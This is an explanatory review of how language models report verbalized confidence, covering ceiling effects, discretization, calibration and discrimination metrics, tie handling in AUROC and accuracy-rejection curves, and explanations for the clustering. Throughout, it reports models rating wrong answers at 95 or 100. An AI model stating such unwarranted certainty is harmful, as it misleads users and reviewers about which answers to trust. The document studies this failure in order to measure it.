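# Ceiling effects and response scales when language models are asked how confident they are

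## What it means to ask a language model for a confidence number

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models answer just as fluently when they are wrong, so people who build on them often also ask for a rating of how likely the answer is to be correct. When the model writes that rating as text, either a number or a phrase, researchers call it verbalized confidence. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any system that returns text.

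Most of these confidence ratings are one of a few round numbers near the top of the scale, so right and wrong answers often get the same score. This pattern depends partly on the elicitation format, which includes the question, when it is asked, and the response scale (the set of answers the model may give).

### One prompt and one reply

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put questions to six models with a template much like this one:

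> Answer the following question. Which planet has the shortest day?
> A. Mercury, B. Earth, C. Jupiter, D. Neptune
>
> Then rate your confidence in that answer as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means no confidence and 100 means absolute certainty.
>
> Use exactly this format:
> Answer: (letter)
> Confidence: (whole number)

A complete reply has two lines, "Answer: C" and then "Confidence: 95". The format is strict because a program has to extract the number. When Dai and Wang did not require an integer in pilot runs, about 8% of replies gave ranges such as "85–90" or other non-integers.

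The model builds this reply from tokens, which are short chunks of text: a word, part of a word, a number. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far, and the software then picks one. It may take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the step repeats. So by the time the text ends in "Confidence:", the letter C is already there and influences what comes next. Say the model now gives "95" a probability of 0.55, "90" a probability of 0.25 and "100" a probability of 0.15, with the rest scattered. Greedy decoding prints 95, and the other candidates vanish from view. Random drawing would print 90 a quarter of the time, for the same question and the same answer. (Some models split a number over two tokens, in which case this happens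 twice.)

The 95 is a probable continuation of that text, and the model produces it without looking up how often it has been right about planets. The number may still carry information about whether C is correct, since the same network produced both, but that needs testing. Dai and Wang examined the token probabilities at the step where the number is produced in two open models, and found that multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability assigned to the five most likely tokens.

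Other experiments collect the rating separately from the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for an integer from 0 to 100 in a separate call after the answer, then divides it by 100. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees the question again with its earlier answer and picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

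### The written number and two other signals

Two other quantities also go by the name of confidence, and neither has to agree with the written 95.

One measure of confidence is the answer's token probability, which is the probability the model gave to "C" just before the software picked it. Another is agreement among repeated samples. If the model answers the planet question ten times with random sampling and gives C eight times, the score is 0.8. For a one-letter answer with no reasoning before it, the two measures are nearly the same, because repeated sampling is a slow way to estimate the token probability.

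In longer answers, the probability a model assigns to the words differs from its confidence that the answer is correct. "Jupiter", "It's Jupiter" and "The planet Jupiter" divide the probability among them although they mean the same. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, therefore objected that token probabilities capture uncertainty about the wording of a claim rather than about the claim. They also tried a variant that avoids this problem by adding "True/false:" after the answer and using the probability of "True". A false sentence can also have high token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word is likely to follow the one before. In addition, many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities.

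Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids the wording problem if something can decide which answers mean the same thing. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) drew ten answers per question, used a second language model to decide which ones matched, and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. This takes ten calls instead of one. The score is also coarse. Xiong and colleagues point out that with five samples it can take only six values.

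### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets eight right, and rates its confidence in every answer at 80. It is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers it rated 80 are correct. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy at every level, so 60% of answers rated 60 should also be right. But identical ratings don't help find the two wrong answers. The model has no discrimination, which is the ability to rate right answers higher than wrong ones.

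Suppose a model gives its eight right answers a confidence rating of 99 and its two wrong ones 97. Discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings, and here it is perfect, since a cutoff of 98 removes both errors and keeps every right answer. Calibration is bad, because every answer rated 97 is wrong.

Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar ratings. They measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that always gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

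Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.064, the gap between 93.6% and 100%. That score looks excellent, but a reader couldn't tell from it alone that the ratings were all identical.

Comparisons between signals can also depend on which property is measured. For ChatGPT on the trivia set TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues found that the written number had about half the calibration error of agreement among ten samples (ECE of 0.068 against 0.140), but the two were nearly equal in how well they served for rejecting answers (0.879 against 0.869). On five mostly reasoning-heavy datasets, Xiong and colleagues found agreement among five samples better on both counts for GPT-3.5, with average ECE falling from 0.250 to 0.187 and average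 AUROC rising from 0.564 to 0.730. Most of the AUROC gain came from the math problems and business ethics, and there was almost none on a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions. Neither paper supports a general conclusion about which signal is better, and I would be wary of drawing one from old models tested on different tasks.

### Ceilings, as test designers understand them

The term "ceiling effect" comes from testing, where it describes many scores lying at or near the highest possible value, so that the test stops registering differences among the people who got them. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, take two points from the dictionary definitions. The first is that scores bunch together and no longer respond to changes in what the test should measure. The second is that the ceiling alters the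 distribution of scores in other ways, such as reducing their variance, which can interfere with some statistical methods. A confidence question should measure the chance that the answer is right.

By a common rule of thumb, a scale has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents get the top score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies this rule to a scale for older patients with spinal fractures. In *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, about half of the trainee science teachers chose the top rating on questions about their courses, well above that limit. In Dai and Wang's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions.

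Whether a ceiling effect appears depends on both the question and who answers it. *Value-Added to What?* (Koedel and Betts, 2009) reports that 90% of Mississippi fourth-graders reached "proficient" in reading on the state test in 2006–07, while 19% did on the national one. Proficiency is a pass mark, not a top score, but the room a test leaves at the top also depends on who takes it. *The Childbirth Experience Questionnaire (CEQ)*, a validation study in Danish mothers, notes that ceilings often appear when researchers use an existing questionnaire with a new population. Language models behave like different populations. Given the same prompt and questions as other models, LLaMA-4-Maverick most often answered 90, but did so only 35.6% of the time.

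The analogy with exams is imperfect because a student with full marks has no way to score higher, whereas a model that writes 100 could have chosen any of a hundred lower numbers. The six models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 permitted values. This use of only a few values is called discretization. It is distinct from a ceiling effect, since a model that only ever wrote 10, 50 and 90 would show discretization without a ceiling.

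A ceiling effect occurs only when answers with different chances of being right get the same score. If the questions are so easy that the model gets them all right, 100 is the correct rating for each, so a column of 100s does not prove that anything is wrong. Psychologists have disagreed about ceiling effects in people's ratings. When a replication of a study on moral judgment failed, the original author blamed a ceiling on the 10-point scale. Šimkovic and Träuble recount that several reanalyses followed, without agreement even on how to demonstrate a ceiling effect.

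### What the scores are for, and what a ceiling costs

The oldest use of a confidence score is abstaining, or selective prediction, in which the system keeps answers rated above a threshold and withholds the rest. Another is escalation, where low-rated answers go to a person or to a stronger and more expensive model. Developers may also show users the score as a guide to how far to trust an answer. Dai and Wang mention a fourth use, in which the model tries to correct itself when the score is low.

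Scaled to 1,000 questions, GPT-4's math results would be 936 right answers and 64 wrong ones, all rated 100. Any confidence threshold would keep all the answers or drop all of them, so the ratings can't be used to abstain selectively. A reviewer with time to check 100 answers could do no better than pick them at random, and should expect to catch six or seven of the 64 errors. A user would see "100%" every time and be misled about once in sixteen answers.

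Milder ceilings still make it hard to adjust the cutoff finely. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42.1% of Dai and Wang's questions, so raising the cutoff from 95 to 96 would send another 421 of every 1,000 answers to the reviewer, with no setting in between. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, even the strictest cutoff, 100, accepts 684 of every 1,000 answers without review. Only 79% of those are right, which leaves about 144 errors that no cutoff can remove.

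That 79% may not be reliable, because it conflicts with the paper's own figures for each dataset. In those figures, Gemini gives a confidence of 100 to around 60% of its wrong answers and 70% of its right ones. With so many ties at the top, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.62, yet the paper reports 0.79. Either one of the published numbers is wrong or the AUROC was calculated some other way. The shares of answers at each rating do not depend on the AUROC.

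Developers can partly correct the confidence numbers they show to users. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, so a developer who has checked this on similar questions can display 85 instead of 95, and the number will be accurate on average. Relabeling doesn't help with deciding when to abstain or escalate, because the right and wrong answers in that group still share the same score.

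### A short history

Researchers first got language models to write down their confidence by training them to do it. In 2022, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and labeled each answer with the model's success rate on that type of problem. After training on these examples, GPT-3 stated its confidence on kinds of arithmetic it had not seen in training. On questions with several correct answers, the written number had a mean squared error of 22.0, compared with 37.4 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability had the lower error, 10.4 compared with 15.5. The results also suggested that the trained model would write a given percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training data.

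In 2023, Tian and colleagues prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 to state their confidence as a probability or a phrase, without first training them to do so. For the commercial models, this stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers.

Later that year, Xiong and colleagues examined the confidence numbers that models gave. A typical reply to a word problem was "3, 85%". Across models and datasets, the ratings were almost all multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, for wrong answers as well as right ones. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, averaged an AUROC of 0.627. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Three years later, Dai and Wang found that the pattern persisted in much stronger models. Each model's three most common numbers made up between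 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings.

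## How to check whether the scores have hit the ceiling

Checking for a ceiling requires a pilot run on at least a few hundred questions with known answers, using the same prompt and response scale as the real task. For each answer, the designer needs to record the model's confidence rating and whether the answer was right.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gives only three different ratings.

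| Rating | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 240 | 10 | 96% |
| 95 | 600 | 510 | 90 | 85% |
| 90 | 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 84% |

The mean rating is 95.5, against an accuracy of 84%.

### Looking at the ratings themselves

The first check is a histogram of the scores with one bar for every whole number. Bars ten points wide could combine 90, 95 and 100, hiding how often each was given. It also helps to plot right and wrong answers separately. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide for psychologists who study how well people judge their own performance, describes discrimination as the separation between those two distributions. Here they overlap heavily, since 95 is the most common rating for both right answers (510 of 840) and wrong ones (90 of 160).

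A spike in the ratings can come from the software instead of the model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected ratings from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The program that read the replies filled in 50 whenever it found no rating, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The first version of the paper reported the resulting AUROC of 0.530 as an oddity of the model. Without the filled-in values, the AUROC was 0.800. A default of 100 would create a false ceiling in the same way, so it's worth reading some raw replies before interpreting any spike.

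The next measure is the number of distinct values, which is 3 out of a possible 101. This count is crude because a rating the model used once adds as much to it as a rating used 600 times. The share of ratings held by the most common values corrects for this. In the example, the top value holds 60% of the ratings and the top three hold all of them. The top-five share is most useful for models that use a dozen or more values. It makes short scales look worse simply because five values make up more of the scale, such as half of a ten-point scale.

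Entropy puts the whole distribution into one number:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with rating $i$. The example gives 0.50 + 0.44 + 0.41, or about 1.35 bits, which is what a model would get by using two and a half values equally often. Equal use of all 101 values would give 6.66 bits. Entropy measures discretization and takes no account of where the values lie, so only the histogram shows whether the crowding is at the top.

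These checks don't use the correct answers, so they can't show that a ceiling does harm. Showing that requires comparing the most common rating with the accuracy of the answers that received it. The model in the example is right 85% of the time when it writes 95, a gap of 10 points. For the six models that Dai and Wang tested, this gap ranged from 10 to 29 points. Comparing accuracy across ratings is also useful. In the example, accuracy falls with the rating, from 96% to 85% to 60%, so the ratings carry information even though they span only ten points at the top of the scale.

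*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) turns checks like these into a pass-or-fail screen. A set of ratings fails outright if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of 50. It can also fail if at least 95% of wrong answers get a rating of 50 or more. All seven small models in the study failed the screen when tested on 524 trivia questions, and on average 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher.

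The 1,000-answer example would also fail the screen, because every rating is above 50. Yet keeping only the answers rated 100 would cut the error rate from 16% to 4%. The result depends heavily on where the cut between high and low confidence is set. When Cacioli moved the cut to 90 in the atlas, 28 of the 33 models passed. A failed screen is a good reason to look at accuracy for each rating, but I don't think it is enough to discard the scores.

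### Calibration error

In the formula for expected calibration error, each group's gap between confidence and accuracy counts in proportion to the group's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. With one group per rating, the example gives 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.115.

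Researchers usually group answers by range instead, often using ten ranges of equal width. When the ratings cluster, most ranges are empty and one or two hold nearly all the answers. Grouping by range doesn't change the ECE in the example, because the model is overconfident at all three ratings and the gaps add up to 0.115 however they are grouped. But suppose another model rates half its answers 100 and gets 80% of them right, and rates the other half 90 and gets them all right. Grouped by rating, its ECE is 0.15. If 90 and 100 share a range, the errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.05, even though the model is less accurate when it gives the higher rating. When there are only a few distinct ratings, using one group per rating is safer.

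ECE also gives a perfect score to a well-chosen constant: 84 every time would get zero here, with an AUROC of 0.5. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, note that critics fault ECE for this reason. The Brier score avoids that. It is the average squared difference between the rating, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

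$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The example scores 0.142, still worse than the 0.134 for an uninformative constant rating of 84, because the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination and the example's ratings are badly overconfident. Relabeling the three ratings as 96, 85 and 60 improves the score to 0.122, which beats the constant and shows that the ratings carry information.

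### AUROC when many answers share a score

Written as a formula, AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(\text{right rated higher})+\tfrac12\,P(\text{tie})$$

The example has 840 × 160 = 134,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 66,600 of them and the wrong answer in 14,100. The other 53,700 (40%) are ties, mostly at 95. Counting each tie as half gives 93,450 out of 134,400, or about 0.70.

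Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this pairwise reading to radiologists, who were rating how suspicious a scan looked. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots, for each cutoff, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area equal to the pairwise score with ties counted as one half. Under a ceiling, how a program treats ties can change the result a lot. In the example, the AUROC would be 0.90 if every tie counted as a success and 0.50 if every tie counted as a failure.

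Ties also hide information that a finer scale might have shown. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader sorted 109 brain scans into five categories, which gave an AUROC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same data gave 0.911. The loss was small because the reader used all five categories. It could be much larger when most ratings share one value. A low AUROC might then mean either that the model cannot tell which answers are wrong or that the scale did not capture that information.

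An AUROC above 0.5 does not prove that a score is usable. Cacioli's seven small models failed the screen but still had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, which Cacioli attributes to the 3–13% of ratings below the ceiling. The ranking within that small group may be real, but a cutoff can only filter out answers from that group.

A high AUROC can also come from the questions rather than the answers. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a difficulty drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and each answer was right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. They then scored several artificial ways of assigning confidence:

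| Confidence given to each answer | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1 at random, with 1 likelier on easy questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The estimator in the top row doesn't use the answer, so it gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence. It still gets an AUROC of 0.83 because right answers come mostly from easy questions. The simulation makes this effect large by spreading difficulty over the whole possible range. On a test with questions of similar difficulty, the same estimator would have a much lower AUROC.

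A confidence score that reflects only question difficulty can work well in a system that passes hard questions to a person. But it can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question, or to detect when a model gets an easy question wrong. Researchers can check for this problem by sampling several answers to each question and comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers within each question.

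### The accuracy-rejection curve

An accuracy-rejection curve is closer to how a developer would use the ratings. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed it for medical classifiers that may decline to give a diagnosis. It plots the accuracy of the answers the system keeps against the share it rejects. A developer who needs a certain accuracy reads across to find the rejection rate, and one who can afford a certain rejection rate reads up to find the accuracy. The example offers three settings besides rejecting everything:

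| Answers kept | Share rejected | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 84.0% |
| Rated 95 or 100 | 15% | 88.2% |
| Rated 100 | 75% | 96.0% |

The accuracy-rejection curve ends, by convention, at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything. The area under it (AUARC) summarizes accuracy across all rejection rates, and higher is better. When scores pile up, the curve has few points, so the area depends on how the analyst connects them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines and gives an AUARC of 0.927 in the example. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next available cutoff and gives 0.895.

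The stepwise version is right for tied scores, because a cutoff can't separate answers with the same rating. Suppose a developer can send at most 45% of answers to a reviewer. The straight line shows 92.1% accuracy at that point, but the best available cutoff rejects only 15% of answers and leaves accuracy at 88.2%. The developer could use the reviewer's remaining time by also rejecting a random half of the answers rated 95. That raises accuracy to 90.0%, which is still below the line because the remaining 95s are no more accurate than the ones removed.

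In the ROC curve, it is correct to draw a straight line across tied scores. Rejecting tied answers at random removes, on average, equal fractions of the right and wrong ones. The axes are shares of all the right answers and all the wrong answers, so the result moves along a straight line. Accuracy is a ratio whose denominator shrinks as answers are rejected, so it follows a curve that falls below the straight line.

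The distortion is worst for the least informative scores. If the model rates every answer 84, the curve has only two points: 84% accuracy when no answers are rejected and, by convention, 100% when all are. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.92, almost as high as the 0.927 for the example's informative ratings. With a stepwise curve, the area for the constant rating is 0.84, the same as the model's plain accuracy.

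Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found both problems in real data. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to label 872 movie-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of the ratings were exactly 95. One cutoff rejected 23.6% of the sentences and left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. A developer who needed 98% would have to use the next cutoff, which rejected 39.7% and so gave the reviewer about 140 more sentences to check.

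They then compared five methods of getting a confidence score on four datasets and computed AUARC both ways. Consistency sampling uses the share of four sampled answers that agree, and verbalization sampling averages the written ratings from four samples. Top-2 asks the model for two guesses and its confidence in each.

| Method (Qwen3-32B) | Share of scores on the five commonest values | Linear AUARC | Stepwise AUARC |
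|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 100% | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Single written rating | 92% | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Top-2 | 93% | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Verbalization sampling | 45% | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last. Four samples allow very few different scores, so linear interpolation draws most of its curve as straight lines between distant points. Token probabilities hardly ever tie, and their score didn't change. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable, consistency sampling fell from first to last of four methods. The crowding also persisted when the models could reason before answering and when the scale ran from 0 to 9.

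This affects published results. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code behind several earlier papers and found that researchers often computed AUARC with a general-purpose area function that joins points with straight lines. The function comes from scikit-learn, a Python library that has a dedicated function for AUROC but none for AUARC. Another toolkit, LM-Polygraph, rejects answers one at a time even when their scores are tied. In the 1,000-answer example, doing this in random order would give about 0.913, roughly halfway between the other two figures. An AUARC for written ratings is hard to interpret unless the paper states how it handled ties.

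### Meta-d′ and what it requires

Fleming and Lau explain that AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks, even if the respondent's self-monitoring is no better. This makes AUROC awkward for comparing models of different ability. In 2012 the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure, meta-d′, that accounts for task performance.

It builds on d′, a measure of performance in two-choice tasks from signal detection theory. Take the task of calling a sentence positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative ones that it calls positive. Then

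$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that is right on 84% of both kinds has a hit rate of 0.84, a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and a d′ of about 2.

The theory assumes that each sentence produces noisy internal evidence. Evidence on one side of a criterion leads to the answer "positive", evidence on the other side leads to "negative", and evidence far from the criterion leads to high confidence. Together, d′ and the criterion determine how well an ideal respondent's confidence could separate right from wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal respondent would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the choices, and 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost.

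In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) describes how to fit meta-d′. The analyst counts how often each rating occurs for every combination of true class and response. A program then searches for the meta-d′ and the confidence criteria that make those counts most probable. A scale with $k$ ratings needs $2(k-1)$ criteria, so three ratings need four and a 0–100 scale needs 200. When ratings pile up at the ceiling, most of the counts are zero. Analysts often add a small number to each count to make the fit possible, but Fleming warns that this can bias the result, particularly with few trials. Meta-d′ cannot be estimated if every rating is the same.

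Crowded ratings don't rule the method out, though. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used it on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 with three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Each model answered at least 10,000 items per task and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. In one case Mistral essentially used only two of the five points, yet every M-ratio in the study was above 0.5 and below 1.

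A bigger obstacle is that meta-d′ is not defined for four-option or open-ended questions, which most confidence studies use. Cacioli (2026) withdrew the M-ratios reported in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* for this reason. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two classes means computing d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of ratings and outcomes, so their ratio stays near 1 however good the ratings are. Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that the ratings remove, which works for any kind of question. That share is about 10% in the 1,000-answer example and zero when every answer gets the same rating.

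Dai and Wang use the name meta-d′ for a different measure: the $z$ of the share of right answers above a confidence cutoff minus the $z$ of the share of wrong answers above it. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type 2 d′ and advise against it because it assumes normal curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, while the theory itself implies that the curves are neither normal nor equally wide. A ceiling makes the problem worse because Dai and Wang add 0.5 to every count to avoid infinite values. If a model rated all 1,000 answers in the example 100, that correction alone would produce a type 2 d′ of about 0.5, simply because right answers outnumber wrong ones. Their comparisons of scales are still informative about type 2 d′, but they don't measure meta-d′ in the standard sense.

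Even standard meta-d′ has limits. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found that many still depended strongly on task performance. For comparing response scales with the same model and questions, AUROC and the table of accuracy by rating are usually enough.

### A harmful ceiling or an easy test

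Since 100 can be the correct rating on an easy test, the most direct way to check for harm is to measure the accuracy of the answers rated 100. If it is close to 100%, the ceiling does little harm on questions like these. The pilot needs enough answers rated 100 to show this. By a common statistical rule, if none of those answers is wrong, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about three divided by the number of answers, which is 1% for 300 answers.

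On an easy test, AUROC can't reliably show whether the scores have hit the ceiling, because its precision is limited by the number of errors, however many answers there are. By Hanley and McNeil's approximate formula, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02 when 160 of 1,000 answers are wrong. When only 16 are wrong, the standard error is almost 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.81. In Cacioli's atlas, an AUROC estimate of 0.818 for GLM-5 on humanities questions was based on three errors.

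The better test is to give the model harder questions with the same prompt and scale. If accuracy and the ratings both fall, the model was rightly confident before. If accuracy falls but the ratings stay at the top, the ceiling is harmful. Cacioli's small models clearly had a harmful ceiling, since most of them got only 59–76% of the trivia questions right but rated nearly all their answers 95 or more. A highly accurate model can still give informative ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.1% of the questions in the atlas, tied for the highest accuracy, and also had the highest AUROC, 0.806.

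Researchers should break results down by subject where there are enough errors, because a good overall result can hide the fact that confidence scores are useless in some subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied and professional subjects, but 0.485 in the natural sciences, which is no better than chance.

A higher AUROC in a newer model also doesn't necessarily mean that the ceiling effect has gone, because the model may make fewer errors while staying almost as confident in those that remain. AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, two of Google's open models. Cacioli checked the 321 questions that the older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. The newer model answered 82.6% of them correctly, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower. Gemma 4 made far fewer mistakes overall, but its mean confidence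 was 90.8 on the 32 questions that only it got wrong. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 for a different reason. The newer model corrected only 35% of the older model's high-confidence errors, but its mean confidence on the rest dropped from 89.1 to 81.2.

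## Why the scores pile up near the top

Models may use only a few numbers for one reason and choose numbers near the top of the scale for another. Researchers have offered five main explanations, which differ on what a new scale would change. If a model copies percentages that are common in text, a scale with less familiar numbers might spread its ratings out. But if training has taught it to sound sure of everything, its ratings should crowd near the top of any scale.

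The explanations also rest on different kinds of evidence. Some studies show only a correlation, such as the same numbers being common in both training text and ratings. In others, researchers alter something inside the model and measure whether the rating changes, which is better evidence of a cause.

### Habits of written text

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so its confidence ratings may imitate the percentages in that text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in a million samples from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Multiples of five were far more common than the numbers around them, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. The paper suggests that the spikes come partly from phrases such as "95% confidence interval" and "100% organic", and from computer code.

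Imitation explains discretization well. It would produce the pattern Dai and Wang saw, where multiples of five held nearly all the token probability. It explains the ceiling less well, because 50% is also one of the spikes and models seldom write it.

The way people use these numbers makes the ceiling even harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues read 100 examples of "100%" from question-and-answer posts. In 44 of them the number was negated, and 22 of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times in answers and 222 times in questions. A model that faithfully copied people answering questions would therefore hedge often. At most,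 models have learned the popular numbers without the doubt that people often express with them.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace confidence ratings to particular training documents. They used OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each question, they searched that data for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the rating. They estimated how learning each document would change the model, and compared that with the change from learning the full exchange. The more similar the two changes, the more influence they credited to the document.

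For OLMo2-13B, the documents about confidence beat the documents about the subject in 56% of comparisons. Some of the confidence documents contained the word "confidence" but had nothing to do with the question. In two smaller OLMo models, the confidence documents won only 41% and 46% of comparisons.

The results for the larger model fit the idea that it learned how people talk about confidence without learning when confidence is justified. But the results hardly changed when the researchers left the rating itself out of the calculation. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, though it also means the method can't explain why a model wrote 95 instead of 60. The researchers also didn't retrain a model without the influential documents, so the evidence for their idea remains correlational.

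If the explanation is right, ratings should cluster at the same numbers wherever those numbers fall on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 137, for example, many ratings should still be 100, even though that would mean only 73% confidence.

### Certainty as the default

A model might also write "certain" by default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested this with short puzzles in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. The question is whether it is in the blue one. The right answer is that it might be, since it could also be in the red one. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the pencil must be in the blue one.

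They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 300 puzzles that had no certain answer and 150 that did. The model could express doubt in free wording, by replying "I don't know", or with a rating from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). On the solvable puzzles it was consistently certain in all three formats. On the unsolvable ones, the format made a large difference:

| Format | Wrongly certain | Errors used in the intervention | Errors corrected |
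|---|---|---|---|
| Free wording | 14% | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 27% | 82 | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 241 | 1 |

The last two columns come from an experiment on the model's internals. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's computation as many separate features. They looked for features that were more active in one type of puzzle and pushed the next word toward "is" or "might".

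In one study, researchers found a small group of features that produced uncertainty in a language model, but no matching group for certainty. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features cut the model's correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on its certain answers. So the model appears to write "is" by default, and "might" only when the uncertainty features are active enough.

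Tripling the activity of those 20 features fixed nearly all the errors in free wording and over a third of those in the "I don't know" format, but only one of the 241 numeric errors. On those puzzles, the token "5" already had about 95% of the probability. The boost slightly lowered the probability-weighted average rating, but the software always printed the most probable rating, which was still 5.

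The researchers tested only one small model, with its reasoning turned off. They treated every rating below 5 as uncertain, so a 4 counted the same as a 1. This lenient rule makes the 80% more striking, but it also means that the three error rates don't measure the same degree of doubt.

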